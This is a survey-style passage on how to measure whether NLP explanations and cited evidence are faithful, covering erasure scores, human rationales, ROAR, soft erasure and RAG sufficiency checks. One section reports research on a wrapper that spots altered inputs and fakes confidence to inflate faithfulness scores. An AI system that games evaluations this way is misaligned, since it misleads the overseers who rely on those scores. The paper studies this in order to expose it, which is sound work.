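DeYoung and colleagues first tested models that select a rationale and then predict from it alone. One used two BERT networks (BERT is a language model from 2018), the first to pick sentences and the second to classify them. Its token F1 against human rationales was 0.81 on FEVER but only 0.13 on BoolQ, where the passages are about ten times as long. Agreement with human rationales also had little relation to accuracy. For example, a version of Lei and colleagues' model classified movie reviews with an F1 of 0.91, but its token F1 for the rationales was 0.29.

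They did not calculate erasure scores for these models because the predictor sees only the rationale. They considered such rationales faithful by construction, provided that the selector and predictor are independent. This condition matters because, as the degeneration example shows, a selector trained together with the predictor can decide the label from the whole text and encode it in the rationale.

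They then tested three ways of scoring every word. Attention uses the weights with which a network combines information from different words. The gradient method measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word's numerical representation. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model to the results. Random scores provide a baseline. The results for two datasets were:

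| Method | Movies: AUPRC | Movies: comp. | Movies: suff. | e-SNLI: AUPRC | e-SNLI: comp. | e-SNLI: suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.416 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

LIME had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores on six of the seven datasets. This may be partly because LIME works much like the test, by altering the input and observing the output. Attention's highlights matched people's best on five datasets, including the movie reviews, but its erasure scores were usually worse than LIME's. On e-SNLI, the words that attention ranked highest were less sufficient than words chosen at random. So the method whose highlights look most human may not be the best at identifying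 the words the model's prediction depends on.

### Why human rationales often score poorly

If people's highlights are the standard for a good rationale, they should also get good erasure scores. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, tested this on six datasets, four of them from ERASER, with four kinds of model. The most accurate model was RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. The researchers reversed the sufficiency score so that 1 is best, and counted negative differences as zero.

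Human rationales often scored poorly, and a better model did not always help. On five of the six datasets, they were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for much simpler models such as logistic regression. Their comprehensiveness for RoBERTa was only between about 0.3 and 0.5. Carton and colleagues give examples of four different causes:

- The annotator left out something the model needed. One person marked the evidence for an album's release date but not the album's title, and the rationale's sufficiency was 0.005.
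- The annotator left out evidence that repeated the rest. A Wikipedia comment contained two personal attacks and the annotator marked one. Sufficiency was 1.0 but comprehensiveness was 0.001, because the other attack was still there.
- The model had not learned the rule. "Sits" and "laying" were enough for a person to see that two sentences contradict each other, but sufficiency was only 0.002.
- The model had a default answer. It assumed that a comment was not an attack unless it saw one, so an empty rationale for a harmless comment scored 0.971 for sufficiency and 0 for comprehensiveness.

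The second cause is redundancy, as in the example of the two lab reports. The last two causes have nothing to do with the annotator, so a low score for a human rationale does not necessarily mean the annotator chose badly.

### Correcting for the model's default answer

To deal with default answers, Carton and colleagues compare each score with what the model does when it sees nothing. The *null difference* is the model's confidence on the full input minus its confidence on an empty one. In terms of ERASER's scores, the normalized versions are:

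- normalized sufficiency = 1 − (sufficiency / null difference);
- normalized comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / null difference.

Both normalized scores are limited to the range from 0 to 1, and higher is better. In the hospital case, the null difference is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80. {A, G} gets a normalized sufficiency of 1 and a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.84, while {A, B} gets 0.19 and 0.94.

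The correction matters more when comparing models. Suppose another assistant gives the lower dose a probability of 0.75 before seeing any documents and 0.95 after seeing the full record. Removing the best possible rationale can only lower the probability to 0.75, so the comprehensiveness is 0.20. That looks low compared with the first assistant's scores, but the normalized comprehensiveness is 1. But when the null difference is close to zero, dividing by it turns tiny changes in confidence into large changes in the normalized score.

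Normalization explained some of the odd results. The nearly empty rationales for harmless Wikipedia comments no longer looked sufficient. In FEVER, removing the evidence had seemed to matter more for refuted claims than for supported ones. Normalization removed most of that gap, which suggests that the model's bias caused it. Similar gaps remained in the movie reviews and MultiRC. The scores also kept changing during training after RoBERTa's accuracy had settled, so two equally accurate versions of one model can give the same rationale different scores.

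Carton and colleagues measured accuracy as well as confidence. On MultiRC, human rationales had an average sufficiency of 0.85, meaning that the model lost some confidence in its original answers when it saw only the rationale, but its accuracy rose. This can happen if distracting text had caused some of the original answers to be wrong. Training the model on rationales alone, so that it was used to short inputs, improved its accuracy on rationales in four of the six datasets.

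### Detecting irrelevant and redundant words

A rationale can get good scores on both measures by including too much. To detect this, Carton and colleagues delete a random 5% of the rationale's words, then 10%, and so on, recalculating both normalized scores each time. They call the resulting graphs *fidelity curves*. Together, the two curves suggest what kind of rationale it is.

| Sufficiency falls | Comprehensiveness falls | Likely explanation |
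|---|---|---|
| slowly | slowly | many words are irrelevant |
| slowly | quickly | words are redundant |
| quickly | slowly | words depend on one another |
| quickly | quickly | the rationale is brief, with few wasted words |

For example, suppose a rationale marks both insults in an abusive comment. If we drop one from the rationale, the rationale is still sufficient, because the model can detect an attack from the other insult alone. But comprehensiveness drops sharply, because the leftover text now contains an insult that is also enough for the model to detect an attack. Now suppose the hospital record contains only report A and the guideline, and the rationale includes both. Dropping either one makes the rationale insufficient, because neither document is enough alone. Comprehensiveness barely changes, because the dropped document is not enough in the leftover text either.

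Human rationales for movie reviews, other film snippets and personal attacks showed the redundant pattern. Those for e-SNLI and MultiRC showed dependence. This fits MultiRC's design, because answering each question requires several sentences. FEVER's curves fell quickly on both measures, which indicates brevity according to the table, although Carton and colleagues attribute it to irrelevance in the paper's text. With only six datasets, they could not tell how much of the overall pattern came from the type of task and how much from the instructions to annotators.

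### Human highlights as a gold standard

These results show that agreement with human highlights is a limited test of whether an explanation identifies what the model used. Suppose the model relied on two insults but the annotator marked only the first. An explanation that correctly includes both loses precision, while one that includes only the first gets a perfect agreement score. Having annotators mark all the evidence would fix this example, but not the case where the model relied on something no person would mark, such as the heading on the parking letter. Carton and colleagues concluded that human rationales should not simply be treated as a gold standard.

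People also disagree about what to highlight. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, studied two hate-speech datasets. In the English one, HateXplain, agreement on the highlighted words was only 0.49 out of a perfect 1. Researchers usually keep only the words that most annotators marked, which discards the rest of the annotators' judgments. The team trained models on these highlights in different ways. On HateXplain, the model with the highest IOU F1 (0.557) had a comprehensiveness of 0.380, while the model with the highest comprehensiveness (0.479) had an IOU F1 of only 0.141 and slightly worse sufficiency.

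Agreement with human highlights can improve while necessity gets worse. *Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2026) had language models classify texts in four languages other than English, quote their evidence, and explain themselves either in the same language or in English. On e-SNLI, asking one model for English explanations raised its agreement with human highlights for Bengali from 0.375 to 0.507. For Hindi, the share of answers that changed when the quoted evidence was masked fell from 0.719 to 0.461, while the share that the model could reproduce from that evidence alone rose from 0.253 to 0.387. Banerjee and colleagues see this combination as a sign of post-rationalization, in which a model attaches a suitable reason to an answer it reached by other means. Redundancy could also produce this combination if the model quoted only one of two overlapping pieces of evidence.

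Human highlights are still useful for checking support, but it takes an erasure test to find out whether the model used the evidence.

### The measures in use in 2025 and 2026

*Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, describes both erasure scores as widely adopted. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) uses the original formulas for a single rationale. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues used the averaged versions on five language models and eight datasets, with the top 10% to 50% of words. They found that removing some of a model's attention layers could change the scores considerably without changing accuracy.

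*Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) used the normalized scores to evaluate a method that tries several rationales for each text and keeps the one whose removal changes the output most. The method's high comprehensiveness is unsurprising, since it selects rationales by almost the same measure. Its sufficiency is more informative, and was significantly better than that of fixed methods in 18 of 24 comparisons. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026), a study of human-rights judgments, also uses the normalized scores.

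A newer "soft" variant needs no cutoff. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) reports a version of it alongside the averaged scores. In this version, a word with an importance of 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying in the sufficiency test and a 20% chance of staying in the comprehensiveness test. The agreement measures are also still used. *EvalxNLP* (2025), a toolkit for comparing explanation methods, includes IOU F1, token F1 and AUPRC. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) uses the criteria to search for a compact rationale that is both sufficient and comprehensive for an existing model, without training a special model to select one.

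Many recent papers keep the names of the scores but change the calculation. Banerjee and colleagues count changed answers instead of measuring confidence, and Sun does the same for rationales of many lengths and averages the results. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts the scores to generated text, where *low* comprehensiveness is better. Readers therefore have to check whether high or low is better for each score before comparing papers. Researchers also dispute whether the scores measure faithfulness at all, partly because text with words deleted is unlike the model's usual input.

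A comprehensiveness score can depend heavily on whether evidence is removed one piece at a time or in a group. In *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records*, Palacios, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested a system that predicts complications in children with diabetes and cites values from their records. On a scale where higher is better, the cited values together had a sufficiency of 0.95. When the researchers removed one citation at a time, comprehensiveness was only 0.08 for type 2 diabetes and 0.05 for type 1. The system cited more than 25 values per record, and many of them supported one another. When the researchers masked the top ten together, the prediction moved by 0.32 on average, compared with 0.065 for ten values chosen at random.

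## Can scores from deleting text be trusted?

An erasure score measures how a model responded to an altered input, but researchers usually want to know what the model relied on in the original input. The score reliably indicates this only if the loss of evidence alone caused the response.

### Inputs unlike the training data

If a tester deletes every word about kidneys from lab report A, the remaining text is unlike anything a laboratory would issue. The assistant may then become less confident either because the evidence is gone or because the text is strange.

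In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large the second effect can be for images. They trained a network on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photos, and it classified 76.7% of the test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image with an average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information, so the first network's drop in accuracy came mostly from the images looking unfamiliar.

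In a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", an explanation method first ranks the pixels in every training and test image by importance. The tester then replaces the top-ranked pixels, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. The further accuracy falls, the better the method was at finding informative pixels.

A small artificial dataset shows the difference retraining makes. Only four of its 16 features carried information, and Hooker and colleagues deliberately ranked the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as the useless features were removed, which made a terrible ranking look good. When the model was retrained, accuracy held until all 12 were gone. On real photos, three popular methods, including Integrated Gradients, seemed to work without retraining but did no better than random rankings once the model was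 retrained.

ROAR requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. ROAR also tests retrained networks rather than the one that needs explaining, and a retrained network can learn to use evidence that the original didn't use. If a tester removed report A from every record and retrained the hospital's assistant, the new assistant could learn to rely on report B. Accuracy might then fall only after both reports were gone. Hooker and colleagues measured accuracy at several levels of removal for this reason.

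A good ROAR score can also have little to do with the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) used two standard filters to smooth the importance maps that explanation methods produce. The filters had no access to the network, so they could not add information about it. Yet smoothing improved the ROAR score in 74 of 81 comparisons with one filter and 76 with the other. This is probably because smoothing turns scattered pixels into solid patches, and removing a patch destroys more information than removing the same number of scattered pixels. Models retrained on bird photos were 71% accurate when a random half of the pixels had been removed, but only 28% accurate when one random rectangle of the same size had been removed.

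### Training models to expect missing words

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, disagree with part of Hooker and colleagues' argument. They argue that, for a given trained model, changing the input is clearly what caused a drop in confidence. They object instead that the size of the drop can depend on things nobody expects an explanation to reflect.

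Suppose a model learned from a dictionary whether single words are positive or negative, and a tester measures a word's importance by replacing it with a mask symbol. The task's training data didn't include that symbol, so the model's prediction for it, and therefore the word's importance score, depends largely on design choices and random starting values. Two models that learned the same thing from the same dictionary could give different explanations.

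One remedy is to show the model incomplete text during training. Each batch includes a second copy of every example, with the same label but most of its words randomly removed. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets, but raised accuracy on incomplete text by up to 22.9 points.

Comprehensiveness scores then fell. On BoolQ, they went from 0.52 to 0.36 for LIME's explanations, and from 0.56 to 0.32 for explanations chosen by trying many random sets of words and keeping the best. Hase and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar text makes it easier to find words whose removal sends the model's confidence to an extreme. The two sets of scores come from differently trained models, so unfamiliar text may not explain the whole fall. Hase and colleagues also cannot guarantee that their training removes all influence of the random starting values.

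Scores also depend on what replaces the deleted text, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns for deletion tests in general. With ordinary models, Hase and colleagues found that hiding words from the attention mechanism or replacing them with a mask symbol usually reduced accuracy less than cutting them out. After their special training, the choice of method made almost no difference.

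Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended the idea by masking anywhere from none to all of the words in half of each training batch. Accuracy on complete text did not fall on any of 16 datasets, although training could take about twice as long. To test an explanation method, they masked the words it ranked highest and checked whether performance fell further than with random masking. They recalculated the rankings after each round because, if two words are redundant, the second can become important once the first is masked. On a set of film-review sentences, leave-one-out did much better than random masking, while one gradient-based method did worse.

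This method avoids ROAR's repeated retraining and tests the same model that people will use. But it was designed for models like RoBERTa, which learn by filling in masked words, and cannot be applied directly to models that write text from left to right. It also requires control over training, so a hospital that buys access to a finished assistant cannot use it.

### Softer erasure

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, instead make the deletion less drastic, so that no word has to disappear completely. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. For a word with an importance of 0.8, their soft comprehensiveness test sets about 80% of those numbers to zero, and their soft sufficiency test keeps about 80% of them. These tests can also distinguish two explanations that highlight the same words but weight them differently,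 which ordinary erasure cannot.

One test measured how often each score rated an explanation from a real method above a random one. Soft comprehensiveness did so in 52.9% of cases, compared with 39.4% for the ordinary version, and soft sufficiency in 46.2%, compared with 34.9%. Even the improved rates are low, since random scoring without ties would reach 50%. Partly erased words are also still unusual inputs, so softer erasure reduces that problem but doesn't remove it.

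### Raising the scores without improving the explanations

Models can often distinguish altered text from ordinary text, which makes it possible to game these scores. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Goodhart’s Law Applies to NLP’s Explanation Benchmarks* by adding a wrapper to an existing model. The wrapper contains a second model that detects whether an input is the original text, only the highlighted words, or the text without those words. If the input is the original text, the wrapper returns the first model's answer unchanged. Otherwise, it replaces that model's confidence with whatever value gives the best score.

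In their example, a model classifies "I like this movie. The acting is great." as positive with 70% confidence, and the explanation highlights "like" and "acting is great". Removing these words leaves "I this movie. The", which the wrapper easily detects as altered.

| | Original model | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the full review | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Confidence on the highlighted words alone | 0.8 | 1.0 |
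| Confidence on the leftover words | 0.4 | 0 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | −0.1 | −0.3 |

The prediction and the explanation are the same in both columns, but the scores suggest that the second explanation is far more faithful.

The effect was just as large on real data. The wrapper raised comprehensiveness by 0.59 on ERASER's movie reviews and by 0.63 on BoolQ, averaged over four ways of choosing the highlighted words. Sufficiency improved by only 0.05 and 0.20, partly because the highlighted movie-review words already gave high confidence. Accuracy on the original texts did not change. On the movie reviews, randomly chosen words reached a comprehensiveness of 0.65 with the wrapper, higher than the 0.38 that LIME, the best genuine method, scored without it.

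Nobody would build such a wrapper by accident, so these results do not show that published scores are inflated. They matter most when a developer has a reason to raise its scores, for example if a regulator or customer required a minimum. Hsia and colleagues also argue that a benchmark should remain valid when people optimize for it, since its purpose is to encourage them to do so.

Scoring rationales with a separate model does not solve the problem. EVAL-X, an earlier proposal, trains an independent model on randomly masked texts and checks whether it can predict the right label from the rationale. Hsia and colleagues tested it with rationales based only on the predicted label, which gave no information about why the original model had made its prediction. They picked the words in each review that were most typical of reviews with that label. With ten words, EVAL-X was right 83.7% of the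 time, close enough to the original model's 92.5% to pass their cutoff.

The wrapper depends on recognizing altered inputs, and Hsia and colleagues acknowledge that it might fail if those inputs looked natural. A tester of the hospital's assistant could therefore replace report B with a normal report from another patient instead of deleting it. The resulting record would be much harder for a wrapper to distinguish from a real one.

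### When two scores disagree

Even exact scores from an honest model can conflict. In the hospital case, {A, G} scored better than {A, B} on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness.

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, found a more extreme case when four methods scored the importance of the words in "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME's explanation ranked worst of the four on sufficiency but best on the share of words that had to be deleted to reverse the prediction, while leave-one-out's ranked best on sufficiency and worst on the share deleted.

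Researchers have tested these scores by measuring their *diagnosticity*, the probability that a score rates the more faithful of two explanations higher. Since nobody knows the true explanation, they paired explanations from established methods with random ones and assumed that the former were more faithful. For BERT, comprehensiveness rated the established method higher in 76.7% of pairs and sufficiency did so in 73.6%. A test of whether deleting the most important word reverses the prediction did so in only 8.1%, because one deletion seldom changes the answer. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also needed at most five runs of the model per explanation, while two of the alternatives needed one run per word.

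These results are a reason to avoid the single-word test, but they depend on the assumption that established methods beat random ones. Hooker and colleagues found that some of the same methods did not beat random ones, at least for images. Some of the established methods also work by deleting words, which may favour scores that do the same. The figures are also hard to generalize. Zhao and Aletras used the same kind of comparison and got 39.4% for ordinary comprehensiveness, but they used different datasets and methods. Their scores were also normalized and counted negative differences as zero, which makes ties more likely.

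Researchers can rely less on this assumption by changing the model in a known way. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses edited models to extend diagnosticity to explanations written in sentences. For example, if a model answers that Rihanna is not a researcher because she is a singer, a good metric should prefer an explanation that gives that reason.

Shanklin and colleagues argued that looking for the most reliable score skips the earlier question of what the explanation means. For explanations that give each feature a number, they compared sufficiency and comprehensiveness with a third measure, *infidelity*. Infidelity is the average squared error when those numbers are used to predict how much the model's score will fall if the features change.

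Any two of the three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. The proof uses a model with four features that scores 20 when all four are present. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness depend only on which two features each explanation ranks highest.

| Importance given to the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
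|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation is best by one measure. The first perfectly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but its top two features alone give a score of only 1. Adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so the model is not unusual.

Shanklin and colleagues describe a measure of this kind by three choices:

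- which altered inputs to compare with the original;
- what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour;
- how to combine the results.

Eight existing measures can be rewritten in this form. Some test whether importance numbers match changes in the model's score, some test whether disturbing the features an explanation names changes the score, and the rest test whether those features are enough to keep the score high. ROAR does not fit the framework because it changes the model as well as the input.

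The hospital case shows how much the first choice can matter. Leave-one-out gives the guideline a score of 0.65 and each lab report 0, while the Shapley values are 0.46 for the guideline and 0.17 for each lab report. If the tester removes one document at a time, leave-one-out has an infidelity of 0, because its scores are exactly those changes, and the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0.03. If the tester removes two documents at a time, leave-one-out does worse, with an infidelity of 0.19 compared with 0.06 for the Shapley values. Its scores imply that removing both lab reports will have no effect, but the probability falls by 0.75.

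Shanklin and colleagues attribute most of this disagreement to ambiguity in what a rationale claims, rather than to measurement error. A rationale is only a set of features, so it could mean that the model needed those features or that they were enough, and the highlighted words don't show which. A faithful explanation has to make an accurate claim, but someone must first decide what it claims, based on how people will use it. Shanklin and colleagues work through this decision for notices that tell people why a lender refused them credit.

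Studies like Chan and colleagues' are still useful once a tester has decided to measure whether the model needed the evidence, because they help show which way of deleting text gives the most reliable answer. But a high diagnosticity for comprehensiveness cannot show that necessity was the right property to measure. Shanklin and colleagues also leave open whether some choices, such as the filler that replaces deleted text, change the claim being tested or only the accuracy of the measurement.

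### Tests on large language models

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers and small language models such as BERT, but recent tests on larger models suggest the same problems remain.

*ICE* (2026) compared ERASER's scores with a test that also deletes random text, using ten frontier models and six reasoning tasks. The explanations were steps in the models' written reasoning. An ERASER comprehensiveness score above 0.5 counted as a pass. An explanation passed the other test if deleting it had a larger effect than deleting random text at least 55% of the time. The two tests disagreed on comprehensiveness in 44% of cases, and in 92% of those, the explanation passed only ERASER's. ERASER's scores in these cases were typically between 0.65 and 0.99, but deleting random text produced similarly high scores. A large drop in confidence may therefore mean only that the model does badly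 when text is missing.

Softer erasure has not ended the disagreement between measures either. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) proposes an explanation method that did well on a soft erasure score. In ordinary deletion tests, the method came second with a Llama model and third with a Mistral model, and it did slightly worse in tests that added words back in order of importance. It spreads importance over many words, so a little noise can change their ranking and affect tests that remove or add words in that order.

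*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) suggests that it is risky to run the erasure test on an open model in place of a commercial model whose probabilities are hidden, because deleting a sentence may affect one model much more than another. It measured how closely the effects of deleting the same text matched across models. The median agreement was 0.451 for sentences but only 0.168 for single words. For sentences in a supplied passage, agreement between open and closed models was 0.365.

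A tester can therefore draw only a fairly narrow conclusion from an erasure score. Suppose that deleting the guideline lowers the probability of "lower the dose" from 0.95 to 0.30. She can conclude that this assistant, with this record, was much less likely to recommend the lower dose without the guideline. To attribute the drop to the guideline's content, she should also delete an unrelated document of similar length and check that the probability barely changes. Palacios and colleagues made a similar comparison in the diabetes study by also masking values at random.

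Deleting whole documents is also safer than deleting words, because real patient records often lack a document, but no real report is missing half its words. A document can still score zero even if the assistant used it, because other documents may contain the same information.

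## Do the retrieved and cited passages support the answer?

An erasure test can show that the assistant's answer depended on the hospital guideline, but not that the guideline justifies the lower dose. The pharmacist can check the justification without rerunning the assistant, by reading the documents and deciding whether they would lead a careful reader to the same recommendation. Researchers automate this check both before and after the model answers. Beforehand, they test whether the retrieved passages could support any answer. Afterwards, they test whether the cited passages support the model's answer.

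### Relevant passages that settle nothing

A search system returns its closest matches even if its collection doesn't contain the answer. *SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) describes several ways relevant passages can fail to justify an answer. Suppose the pharmacist asks what dose the patient should get.

- A relation may be missing. One passage mentions that doctors often prescribe the drug to kidney patients, but not at what dose.
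- A step may be missing. The guideline gives the dose for poor kidney function, but no lab report shows how well this patient's kidneys work.
- A conflict may be unresolved. Two guidelines give different doses, and nothing shows which is current.

A checker that scores each passage separately can miss these problems. If it uses the highest score, an answer can pass because of one convincing guideline even though the lab report is missing. Averaging the scores can let an answer pass despite a passage that contradicts it, because the neutral passages dilute that passage's score.

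Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define the missing property in *Sufficient Context*. A context, the text that the model receives with a question, is sufficient if some answer is plausible given the information in it. Despite its name, this property is a kind of support, because it doesn't depend on what any particular model does with the passages. It also doesn't depend on knowing the right answer, so a system can check it before answering, but a context can be sufficient for a wrong answer, such as a dose from an outdated guideline.

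Readers may combine facts but not guess at missing ones. If the question is which country Ali lives in, a passage placing him in Paris is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the passage sufficient.

Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply this definition, and its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. They then tested several models on 452 questions about current facts from the FreshQA dataset, and on 500 questions each from HotPotQA and Musique, which often require facts from more than one passage. The context was insufficient for 55.4% of the Musique questions.

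The models declined fewer questions when they were given retrieved passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o barely changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is desirable, since the passages often contained the answer. But when they did not, the models frequently gave a wrong answer instead of declining. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) quotes one comparison from the study in which wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no context to 66.1% with insufficient context.

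The strongest models also answered 35–62% of questions *correctly* when the context was insufficient. Sometimes they could guess, as with yes-or-no questions, and sometimes the passages supplied part of the information and parametric knowledge supplied the rest. Always declining would lose these correct answers, so Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to decide when to answer. Among the questions the model answered, this raised the share answered correctly by 2–10%. But a correct answer from insufficient passages is a problem for the pharmacist, because she can't confirm it from the documents.

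### Detecting the gap

Models may still answer from insufficient passages when told to decline. Chen and colleagues instructed 12 open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. Each model received 300 questions with sufficient passages and 300 with insufficient ones. Depending on the model, they answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient passages. Some also refused many of the questions with sufficient passages, up to 29.7%. Larger commercial assistants may do better.

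The RINSE detector uses only the question and the passages. It adds up three scores: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage contains a phrase that could be the answer, and whether a small language model classifies the passages, taken together, as sufficient. The test paired sufficient passages with insufficient ones and counted how often RINSE ranked the sufficient side higher. Guessing would score 0.5. RINSE averaged 0.837 over six datasets, compared with 0.746 for the best earlier method and 0.784 for GPT-6 Luna, a commercial model prompted directly. The comparison may understate GPT-6 Luna's performance, because it gave only yes-or-no verdicts, which tied on 26–57% of pairs, and each tie counted as half. On passages from real search systems, the gap was smaller, with RINSE at 0.813 and GPT-6 Luna at 0.800.

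When researchers deliberately make passages insufficient, they can leave clues unrelated to sufficiency. If they delete a needed passage, a detector can do well by counting passages. On the IIRC dataset, the number of passages alone scored 0.891. RINSE scored 0.926 there, but only 0.773 on pairs with equal numbers of passages. If researchers instead swap the needed passage for another, the replacement usually shares fewer words with the question, and on HotpotQA that clue alone scored 0.941. Adding the same 20 passages to both the sufficient and insufficient sets reduced that score to 0.510, close to guessing, but a classifier that saw only the passages, without the question, still scored 0.743.

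SURE-RAG also takes a proposed answer and labels it supported, refuted or insufficiently supported. It compares the answer with each passage and combines the results, taking into account the strongest support, the strongest contradiction and any disagreement. Qiu and colleagues tested it on 4,026 examples they built from HotpotQA by removing or replacing evidence or altering the answer. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, was 0.908, compared with 0.652 for averaging the passage scores. On a shared sample of 438 examples, GPT-4o scored 0.728 and an uncalibrated version of SURE-RAG scored 0.895.

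These results may also be partly due to how the test set was made. Word overlap alone scored 0.610. Removing the retrieval scores, which came from the construction of the examples, lowered uncalibrated SURE-RAG's score from 0.895 to 0.837. On HaluBench, a benchmark of more natural errors, the ranking reversed, with GPT-4o scoring 0.739 at identifying unsafe answers and SURE-RAG only 0.334.

SURE-RAG's advantage over averaging also depended on how many questions the system declined. When the system answered only the 30% of questions with the highest SURE-RAG scores, 16.4% of its answers lacked support, compared with 25.9% for averaging. The gap narrowed to 36.0% against 37.8% when it answered half the questions, and at 70% SURE-RAG was slightly worse, with 54.6% against 53.5%. Such a detector could help a hospital choose a small group of answers to show first, but it could not make most answers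 safe to show.

### Citation recall and precision

Once the model has answered, the tester can check its citations. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, created the ALCE benchmark, whose two citation scores later work often uses. A separate model judges whether a passage entails a statement, meaning that the statement is true if the passage is. The scoring then works as follows:

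1. Split the answer into statements, usually sentences.
2. For each statement, join all the passages it cites. *Citation recall* is 1 if together they entail the statement, and 0 if they don't or if there are no citations.
3. If recall is 0, every citation for that statement has a *citation precision* of 0.
4. If recall is 1, test each citation. It is irrelevant, with a precision of 0, if it does not entail the statement by itself **and** the other citations still entail the statement without it. Otherwise its precision is 1.
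5. Average recall over the statements and precision over the citations.

The second condition in step 4 is a leave-one-out test, but it removes a passage from what the *judge* reads and doesn't rerun the model that wrote the answer. A perfect score therefore doesn't show whether that model used the passage.

Suppose the assistant writes "This patient's poor kidney function calls for the lower dose" and cites lab report A, guideline G and a normal chest X-ray. The judge finds that the statement needs a lab report and the guideline to support it.

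| Citation | Supports the statement alone? | Do the other two support it? | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | no | no | 1 |
| Guideline G | no | no | 1 |
| Chest X-ray | no | yes | 0 |

Recall is 1 and average precision is 2/3, which is reasonable. Now suppose the assistant cites lab report B instead of the X-ray.

| Citation | Supports the statement alone? | Do the other two support it? | Precision |
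|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | no | yes | 0 |
| Report B | no | yes | 0 |
| Guideline G | no | no | 1 |

The rule treats each of the two lab reports as irrelevant because they are redundant. Average precision therefore falls to 1/3, so a second lab report that confirms the problem scores worse than an irrelevant X-ray.

Gao and colleagues did not intend to penalize repeated evidence. They note that people often cite redundant sources for credibility, which readers may welcome in medical advice. Their rule does not penalize a redundant passage that supports the whole statement by itself. If two letters each contained both the lab result and the dosing rule, both would have a precision of 1. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the rule does not detect partial support, which is what each lab report provides.

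The ALCE experiments also show that similarly correct answers can differ widely in how well their citations support them. ChatGPT answered a set of ambiguous factual questions either after reading five retrieved passages or from memory. In the second case, a search tool then attached the best-matching passage to each statement. The answers contained 40.4% of the expected facts with the passages and 38.3% from memory, but citation recall was 73.6% with the passages and only 26.7% from memory. High citation scores don't guarantee a useful answer either, because a system can get almost perfect scores by copying the top search result and citing it. ALCE therefore measures correctness and fluency separately.

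### Testing the reference evidence

Many benchmarks compare a system's evidence with *gold* evidence, the passages that the benchmark's creators marked as containing the answer. Like human highlights, gold evidence can be incomplete. Sharma, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *CoverSynth*, describe a program that generates questions and gold evidence from a company's documents, and they check the evidence by giving it to a reader model, Claude Opus 5. They calculate three scores:

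- *sufficiency*, the share of questions that the reader answers correctly from the gold evidence alone;
- *uniqueness*, the share of those questions that it gets wrong when it sees only three similar passages from outside the gold evidence;
- *necessity*, the share of pieces of gold evidence whose removal makes it answer wrongly, counting only questions it answered correctly from the full gold evidence.

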